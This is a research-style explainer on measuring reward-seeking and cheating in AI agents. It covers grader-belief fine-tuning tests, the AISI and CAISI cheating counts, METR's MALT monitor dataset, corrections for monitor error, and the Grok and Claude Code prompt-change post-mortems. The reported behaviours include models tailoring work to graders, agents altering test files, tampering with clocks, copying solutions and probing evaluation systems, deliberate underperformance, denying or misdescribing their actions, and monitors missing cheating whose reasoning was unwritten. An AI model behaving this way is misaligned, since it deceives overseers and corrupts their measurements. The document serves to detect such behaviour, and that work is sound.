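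NeMo Gym's `gym.verify.success_rate` is easy to misread because it measures the share of grading calls that finished without an error. A grader that correctly fails every answer therefore has a success rate of 100%. A separate NVIDIA package, NeMo RL, exports the average reward through OpenTelemetry as `rl.reward.mean`. According to NVIDIA's *Observability*, NeMo RL can also produce a span for each round of reward calculation, but telemetry is off by default. Like any metric, the average reward can't replace records of individual reward calls.

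He and colleagues also used AI agents to read stored runs, and found several cases in which a coding agent had obtained the reference solution instead of writing its own. In response, they hid the project's history and restricted network access. These runs would probably not have shown up in the score–accuracy gap, since a copied reference solution also passes an independent test.

### Identical logs, different motives

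A correct answer also reveals little about why a model gave it. Two models could both fix the shop's discount bug properly, one because it aims to do what the shop wants, and the other because it aims to satisfy the grader and expects the grader to test the discount. Their edits, tool calls and scores could be identical, and the gap would be zero for both. They would behave differently only when satisfying the grader meant doing something other than what the shop wanted, which might first happen after deployment.

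In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI systems. They distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, which can come from a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without the model considering the grader. A reward-seeker can behave impeccably while it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

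### Counting talk of graders

An operator could search for reward-seeking in the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya did this for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside a scenario's story. Over part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment test samples in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming more broadly also rose in ordinary capability tests.

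The count therefore reflects a real change, but it is a weak measure of motive. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing or scoring it. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. A fixed list of keywords would have missed more and more of the reasoning as training went on.

A falling metagaming count is also ambiguous. In a test that pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of this training to 2.7% in the released version of o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which. In another test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to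 58.3%.

A model's written reasoning may also not match its actions. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Final actions aimed at the grader appeared in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without the reasoning. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

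Explicit talk of this kind is rare in live use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures count only cases that a monitor flagged and a person confirmed, so the true rates could be higher. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by Højmark and colleagues, calls reasoning about graders "a poor systematic measurement tool".

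### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues instead changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how their behaviour shifted. The basic test works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a feature of code with no right answer. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a compact expression called a list comprehension.
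2. They choose a rival to the grader, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership.
3. A language model writes thousands of documents from a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the rival prefers loops. The documents include news articles, internal memos and academic papers. A second set reverses the two preferences.
4. The researchers fine-tune (further train) one copy of the model under study on each set.
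5. Both copies attempt the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.
6. They subtract one rate from the other:

```
grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them
           − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops
```

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the rival's preferences would have a negative gap. The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models respond, because a model could imitate any example they included.

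The test includes a rival because an earlier version failed. When the documents described only one party, models drew conclusions about the others. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It started using comprehensions because it reasoned that the leadership must support the law. A model that learns only about the grader might likewise assume that users share the grader's preferences. Giving the grader and users opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

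Fine-tuning is meant to make the belief about the grader's preference part of what the model already knows. The researchers chose it over stating the preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. When they gave GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, it treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code that the user wanted.

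To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by a gap of 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and note that the original model already favoured the grader. This is still a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size.

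### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from o3's training in capabilities such as coding. None had undergone safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the researchers tested three coding-style features and six pairings of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which they expected to matter little. Testing each combination in both directions required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

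The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever alternative the grader was paired with. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, though they should have changed too if later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from documents. The trend was strong on short Python tasks but mixed on longer programming exercises, which are closer to real work.

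The researchers then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed for the job. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
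| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Strikingly, it mostly kept its word once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said that the leadership preferred completion. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in the test with falsified records.

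### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with flawed scoring. Both had learned to alter the test files instead of solving the problems. If the method works, these models should show a larger grader gap than the original models.

In the version based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages, but each is a difference between two rates, so the second doesn't mean that the model cheated 86% of the time. Both figures cover a single feature, comprehensions, on short Python tasks, and average the results against three rivals. Against users alone, the gap rose from 29 to 83 points.

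The second model, based on Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15 points on the same measure. Redwood had independently judged that this model learned the lesson less deeply, which fits the smaller change. But the test may also suit Kimi less well, because the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership and Kimi isn't an OpenAI model. On other tasks and features, the cheating models generally had larger gaps than the originals. The main exception was Kimi on the promise-keeping task, where the estimates were very uncertain.

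The documents never mentioned altering test files. A model that had learned only to alter test files would have had no obvious reason to change its coding style to suit the grader. The larger gaps therefore suggest that training on a flawed grader can teach a model a broader habit of tailoring its work to graders.

### Limits of the test

The evidence for a trend during training comes from one model family and one stretch of training, and most of the tasks were short. The test also compares only the parties in the documents, so it wouldn't detect whether a model gives more weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

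The researchers assume that fine-tuning changes only the intended belief, but they didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models across a broad range of unrelated prompts. The documents for one party might also be more convincing than those for another. That could distort a single gap, but Højmark and colleagues argue that it can't explain a change between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was fine-tuned on the same documents.

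A small gap is hard to interpret. On an unfamiliar model, a gap near zero could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents had no effect. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs in complicated tasks. Future models might also recognise the planted beliefs and hide their response.

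Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training could be an early sign that a grader is rewarding something its developers didn't intend, although nobody has validated this use. Each comparison needs at least two fine-tuned copies, so the test suits occasional checks of saved checkpoints better than continuous monitoring. To make these checks comparable, a developer would need to store the gap along with the checkpoint, both sets of documents, the tasks and each answer.

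## Counting forbidden shortcuts in test transcripts

Researchers can measure how often an agent breaks the rules, whatever its motive, by reading transcripts and counting violations. This doesn't require fine-tuning many copies of the model, as testing for reward-seeking does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published such a count in July 2026. All five models it covered had tried to cheat, in roughly 8% to 14% of runs. Those percentages depend on AISI's definition of cheating, its monitor's mistakes and the choice of denominator.

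### AISI's count

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a model taking an action that is outside a task's scope or explicitly forbidden by the rules to reach its goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

The tasks tested hacking skill. The model had to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, for example by analysing a compiled program or exploiting a security flaw. Because hacking was the assignment, whether an action counted as cheating depended only on the scope and the rules. An agent was allowed to attack the target but not, for instance, the machine it was running on, and nobody prompted the models to cheat.

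A language-model monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run, then labelled the run and individual actions within it. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor probably still misses some cases, AISI describes its rates as lower bounds. The rates include failed attempts. AISI says that its staff also review transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability score, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those scores.

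AISI published the rates in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives them as numbers, including 67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* also reports 475 runs per model. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) adds the counts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts below for the two Claude models are the only whole numbers that fit the reported percentages.

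| Model | Flagged runs (of 475) | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 8.5–14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6.5–11.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5.4–10.2% |

The intervals are not AISI's. They come from the usual approximation for a proportion p observed in n runs:

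```
margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)
```

For GPT-5.4, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 1.5 points, with a margin of 4.3 on that difference, so we can't tell from these data which cheats more. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview differ by 6.3 points, with a margin of 4.0, which is unlikely to be chance if the formula's assumptions hold.

The formula's assumption that runs are independent is doubtful. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's suite contains 95 capture-the-flag tasks. Since 95 × 5 = 475, each model probably attempted every task five times, and an agent that finds a loophole in a task once may well find it again. If all five attempts at a task always went the same way, 475 runs would contain no more information than 95, and the margin for GPT-5.4 would grow from 3.1 to 7.0 points. Comparing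 models task by task would recover some of the lost precision, provided the log records each run's task and attempt number.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

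Investigators should record whether an agent admits an action separately from whether it admits the action was wrong. An agent that replies "I looked up a published solution, which was allowed" has disclosed the action and disputed the rule, and the disclosure is the useful part. The Next Web conflated the two when it wrote that most models "would not admit they had done anything wrong". The results don't show how often agents that followed the rules would confess to breaking them, so they give no false-positive rate for this method.

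The chain of thought was no more dependable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. A monitor that read only the reasoning from the cheating cases would have caught at most 13% of them for Opus and 60% for Sol. Opus varies how much reasoning it writes at each action, and sometimes writes none, so the missing text is not evidence of concealment. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. In some other runs, a model's reasoning did include the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then went ahead.

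### The American transcript search

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had searched its own old transcripts for cheating in 2025. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the tool. For each run, three language models receive:

- a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category
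- the full transcript
- the original score and the intended solution

Each reviewer model reported any cheating it found, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. An average confidence of 5 or more counted as a detection. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

Hamin and Edelman (2025) give the share of runs in which cheating produced a successful solution, again as lower bounds.

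| Test | Shortcut | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version), known security flaws | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

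These figures are far below AISI's partly because they exclude failed attempts. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, some in most of their attempts, and no guess was right. Agents also edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

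CAISI and AISI also define cheating differently. According to its *Background*, CAISI counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if no rule forbade it, because such a solution spoils the measurement. In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o overwhelmed a server with data when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. CAISI's instructions at the time didn't require the agent to use that flaw. CAISI counted the run as cheating, but under AISI's definition an analyst would first have to decide whether the action was outside the task's scope.

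The percentages also combine results from several models. CAISI ran each of five models once on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All five cases of code written to fit the tests came from o4-mini, so the pooled rate of 0.2% averages a rate of 1.0% for o4-mini and zero for the other four models.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers that, for example, flag every internet search, and narrowing the criteria afterwards. Reviewers spend some time on false alarms, but they are less likely to miss a category of cheating that nobody thought to search for. Telling CAISI's reviewers the intended solution and rewriting ambiguous task rules both made them more accurate. Rewriting the rules also changed the agents' instructions, so better rules improve both the test and its monitoring.

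### Testing a monitor on labelled runs

Neither AISI's report nor CAISI's gives its monitor's recall or false-positive rate. To measure these, an evaluator needs runs whose correct labels are known.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, built such a collection in 2025. Its MALT dataset (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. The main labels cover reward hacking and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The dataset has three parts:

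| Part of MALT | Runs | Did a person check each run? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a labelled behaviour | 1,676 | Yes |
| Benign controls | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

METR staged most of the labelled behaviour. In 1,505 runs, it instructed a model to sabotage tasks, refuse selectively or behave in similar ways, then had another model edit mentions of those instructions out of the reasoning. Only 103 runs contain unprompted reward hacking, and in 32 runs an agent gave up unprompted with ample resources left.

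Measuring false alarms requires correctly labelled benign controls. METR estimates that about 6% of the presumed benign runs are mislabelled. If these runs were used as controls, a perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled ones and appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%. METR therefore tested its monitors only on runs that people had checked.

In those tests, a language model read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated for context, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, recall was 0.87 for reward hacking and 0.78 for sandbagging.

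The recall of 0.87 is based on only about 100 examples of reward hacking, so it has a margin of error of six or seven points. It may also be too high, because METR found those examples through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, and cheating that leaves no such traces is probably under-represented. AISI's hand-found examples have a similar weakness, because cases that people overlooked can't count against the monitor. A monitor can miss even obvious cases. In one MALT run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program tampered with the clock instead. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and credited it with valid optimisations.

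Hiding the agent's reasoning from METR's monitors made them worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference to detecting reward hacking, although few of the relevant reward hacking runs had visible reasoning. This fits AISI's experience. A forbidden shortcut usually appears in the agent's actions, but deliberate failure can look like ordinary failure.

### Checking the runs that nobody flagged

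A borrowed dataset shows how a monitor performs on someone else's tasks. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a joint guide from AISI, CAISI, METR and others, recommends that evaluators also label a sample of their own runs. The sample should include runs the monitor passed, and labellers should ideally not see the monitor's verdicts.

Suppose a monitor flags 400 of 10,000 runs. Reviewers read all 400 and confirm that 300 contain a forbidden shortcut. They also read a random 200 of the 9,600 unflagged runs and find two more. Two in 200 is 1%, which implies about 96 missed cases among all the unflagged runs, so estimated recall is 300 out of 396, or 76%. Using 300 out of 302 would be wrong because it counts only the missed cases found in the sample. The 95% interval for two in 200 runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which puts recall anywhere between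 47% and 96%. Narrowing this range means reading many more unflagged transcripts, and a later section discusses what that requires. Dubois and colleagues list the appropriate size of a validation sample as an open question.

Agreement with human labels also doesn't correct a poor definition. Dubois and colleagues built a monitor for refusals in hacking tests and validated it on 400 samples, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of 1. When they reviewed the results, they noticed agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this.

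### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Once an evaluator knows a monitor's error rates, the share of runs that it flags can be corrected. Specificity is the share of good runs that the monitor leaves alone, or one minus the false-positive rate. Flags come from two sources:

```
flagged rate = recall × true rate
             + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
```

The first term is the cheating that the monitor catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

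```
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)
          / (recall + specificity − 1)
```

Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. With a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, a flagged rate of 10% implies a true rate of 0.07 / 0.77, or about 9.1%. In 1,000 runs, about 91 would contain a forbidden shortcut. The monitor would catch about 73 of these and wrongly flag about 27 of the other 909, for 100 flags in total.

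With the same monitor, a flagged rate of 3% gives an estimated cheating rate of zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags. A flagged rate of 2% gives a negative estimate. That can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it suggests that the assumed specificity is wrong.

The formula also shows that AISI's rates are lower bounds, as it claims, only if its work on the monitor left very few false positives. Missed cases lower the flagged rate relative to the true rate, and false alarms raise it. With the invented error rates used here, the two effects cancel when the true rate is about 13%. Correcting for them would raise GPT-5.4's rate from 14.1% to 14.4% but lower Mythos Preview's from 7.8% to 6.2%. A more reliable method is to have people check every flag, as CAISI did for successful cheats. If they remove all the false alarms, specificity is effectively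 1, and the true rate is the confirmed rate divided by recall.

When shortcuts are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the monitor's specificity. Suppose an evaluator estimated the 97% specificity from 100 clean runs, three of which the monitor flagged. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate is then about 0.6% to 8.5%. If the monitor flagged 10% of the test runs, the true rate could be anything from about 2% to 12%, even if the recall of 0.80 were exact. The correction also divides the sampling margin by 0.77, which would widen GPT-5.4's margin from 3.1 points to 4.1.

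A monitor may also make different errors on different models. If two agents both cheat in 10% of runs, but the monitor's recall is 0.9 on one and 0.6 on the other, it will flag 9% and 6% of their runs, assuming no false alarms. This may bias AISI's comparison, because the monitor had much less reasoning to read for some models than for others. METR's result suggests that the effect may be small for this kind of behaviour. Dubois and colleagues warn that language models sometimes favour text from models like themselves, which is another source of bias. Evaluators who want to rank models should estimate recall and specificity separately for each one.

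### When the count is zero

The margin formula fails when a monitor finds nothing, because it gives 0% plus or minus zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a run of clean results became implausible. If each run has a probability p of containing the event, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound:

```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n
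```

For 475 runs, the size of AISI's test, the bound is 0.63%, so a model with no detected cheating could still cheat about once in 160 runs.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found no successful use of later code by Opus 4, GPT-5, o4-mini or DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 498 tasks each. The upper bound on each model's rate is 0.60%, but this covers only cheating that the tool could detect. If the tool caught 80% of cheating cases, the bound on all of them would be 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75%.

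Small tests support much weaker conclusions. In a later exercise, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. If each model had about 17 runs, a model that took no forbidden shortcuts in them could still have a true rate of 16%.

### Runs, steps and opportunities

AISI divides by the number of runs, which shows how often a task involves cheating. But this gives every cheating run the same weight, although the behaviours in its study ranged from submitting guessed answers to attacking systems outside the test. In the most serious case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. A single run can also contain several kinds of cheating, so the rates for each kind can add up to more than the overall rate.

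Longer runs also give an agent more chances to cheat. If every step had an independent 0.1% chance of being a cheat, 9.5% of 100-step runs would contain at least one, and so would 39% of 500-step runs. An agent could look less honest just because it works for longer. Dividing the number of cheats by the number of steps corrects for this but distorts the comparison in another way, because agents differ in how much they do per step and some get stuck repeating themselves.

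In an extreme example from an earlier AISI study of 6,390 hacking-test transcripts, one of the nine models would have outweighed the other eight in a count per tool call. AISI found that this model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, and that about 95% of its messages in those runs were variants of the same apology. It usually entered them through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

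The third choice is to divide by opportunities, meaning runs in which the agent had a shortcut available and some reason to take it. Suppose two agents both cheat in 20% of the runs in which they get stuck. If one gets stuck in half its runs and the other in a quarter, their rates per run will be 10% and 5%, even though they respond to getting stuck in the same way. In AISI's results, models that failed more often didn't always cheat more. The Decoder gives success rates on AISI's hardest tasks for four of the five models, and Opus 4.7 had the lowest, at 48.6%, but it cheated less often than every model except Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models.

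In the impossible programming tasks of Zhong and colleagues, agents can take a forbidden shortcut in every run. Ordinary tests may have loopholes in only some tasks. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks, and several models exploited the same few. If only three tasks had a loophole and all 15 had the same number of runs, the overall rate of 4.8% would mean that agents took the shortcut in 24% of the runs where it existed. To calculate this second rate, an evaluator has to record which tasks have a loophole, but usually learns of one only after an agent has used it.

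## Recording changes to system prompts: Grok and Claude Code

A cheating rate like AISI's is measured under one set of instructions, and an operator can change those instructions in seconds without retraining the model. Two companies have published accounts of such changes going wrong. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained two failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025, and Anthropic explained three faults in Claude Code in 2026.

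### Grok's unauthorised edit in May 2025

Grok replies to people who tag it in posts on X. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and a streaming service. xAI said the next night that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. VentureBeat noted that the company did not name anyone or give technical details of the change.

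The edit was probably live for less than 21 hours, since an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) places the fix on the same day. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a few hours of strange replies. In its explanation, xAI doesn't say when its staff noticed.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and the editor bypassed it. A log of approvals would not have prevented that unless the software also checked the log before it loaded a prompt. With such a check, the harness would have found no approval for the new text, kept the old prompt and alerted someone at 3:15 a.m.

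Something similar had happened in February, when an employee added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the prompt at the time and found the line themselves. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, told them the company had reverted it as soon as people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025).

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, which keeps a public history of every change to a file, and to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes a third promise, a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

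### The July failure

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had added obsolete instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and xAI switched the bot off about 16 hours after the update. If "morning" means 6 a.m. or later, detection took at least seven hours and the shutdown came at most nine hours after that.

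xAI then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see how the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and one that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The record that would have saved time is the full text sent to the model before and after 11 p.m. Comparing the two would have revealed the added lines at once, and staff could have restored the earlier text before working out which line did the damage.

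Outsiders could not confirm this account from the published prompts. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompts' published history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

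The published prompt also contained a suspicious line. PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces the edit that deleted this line on 9 July. The timing fits xAI's explanation better, because the hidden instructions were added hours before the worst replies and the published line was added days before. But xAI removed both and its statement included no ablation results, so the published line may have contributed. The paper confuses the July incident with the one in May when it attributes the July replies to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for May.

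### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In effect | Duration | Record that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April | 34 days | The effort setting and outcome of every run |
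| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April | 15 days | What the harness removed from each request |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 – 20 April | 4 days | Test results with and without each prompt line |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long pauses sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that the model was slightly less intelligent at medium, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Users began complaining soon after the release. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company eventually reversed the change.

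The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had made earlier choices. Code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff failed to catch the bug. It affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A log of deletions would have exposed the repetition. Cache data could also have pointed to it, because each deletion forced the service to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. Anthropic thinks this reprocessing is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

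The third change told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic made the change to prepare for Opus 4.7, a particularly wordy model, but the limits also affected two older models. Several weeks of testing found no problem. During the investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately reverted the prompt. The post-mortem doesn't date that result, so detection took between zero and four days.

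The faults were harder to diagnose because they overlapped. Two were active together from 26 March to 7 April, and each affected a different group of users. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It says users helped it find the faults by sending reports or posting reproducible examples. The length limits also took effect on the same day as Opus 4.7's release, so a simple comparison of results before and after 16 April would have mixed the effects of the new prompt and the new model.

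Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence, and have more staff use the public version.

### Hashes and approval records

An operator can build a reliable history of prompt changes from the hashes described earlier:

1. When someone saves a prompt, the system computes a hash of the full text and stores the text under it.
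2. A second person reviews the difference from the old prompt. The system logs both hashes, the author, the approver, the reason and the time.
3. Before loading a prompt, the harness computes its hash again and looks for an approval. If it finds none, it keeps the last approved prompt and raises an alert.
4. The harness writes the hash on every run.
5. An analyst compares the outcomes of runs under the old and new hashes.

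The minimal record proposed earlier needs two more fields for this, one for the approver and one for the reason. An entry for the shop's coding agent might be:

```
audit.prompt.old_hash     = "9c41..."
audit.prompt.new_hash     = "e07b..."
audit.prompt.changed_by   = "developer-12"
audit.prompt.approved_by  = "reviewer-3"
audit.prompt.reason       = "Shorten progress messages"
time                      = 2026-05-11T09:12:00Z
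```

The reason field helps later reviewers judge whether a change achieved its purpose. If the purpose was to shorten messages, they should check message length as well as the success rate.

The person who edits the prompt should not be able to edit the log. AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* recommends storing audit trails in a form nobody can alter, and marking each deployment on the charts that operators watch. Operators can then see a drop next to the change that may have caused it.

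Strict approval could slow repairs, since a prompt edit is often the fastest way to fix a misbehaving model. The simplest exception is to let staff restore any previously approved prompt without a new review, which would have been enough to undo the May edit.

### How many runs reveal a three-point drop?

Suppose an edit reduces an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a conventional 5% significance test, an operator needs roughly this many independent runs under each prompt:

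```
runs = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
     = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009
     ≈ 2,940
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The total is nearly 5,900 runs. With 475 runs under each prompt, the size of AISI's samples, the chance of detecting the drop would be about 20%. A harmful edit can therefore easily pass a test suite of a few hundred tasks.

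Running the same tasks under both prompts requires fewer runs, because most of the random variation between easy and hard tasks cancels out. If 6% of tasks succeed only with the old prompt and 3% only with the new one, the difference is still three points, but about 780 tasks, or 1,560 runs, are enough to detect it.

Live traffic supplies more runs, but comparing this week with last week can mislead because users may have brought different work. Assigning each run at random to the old or new prompt avoids this problem. If only 5% of runs get the new prompt, the operator needs about 1,600 runs with the new prompt and about 31,000 with the old one. That is more runs in total than an even split would need, but fewer users encounter a bad edit.

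An average can also hide a serious fault in a small group. If a bug like Anthropic's affected the 10% of sessions that users resume after a break, and cut their success rate from 80% to 50%, the overall rate would fall to 77%, a drop that takes thousands of runs to detect. Among resumed sessions alone, about 36 runs under each version would be enough. The operator can make that comparison only if the log records which sessions were resumed. An analyst who checks many groups will find some drops by chance, and should confirm a suspicious result on new runs.

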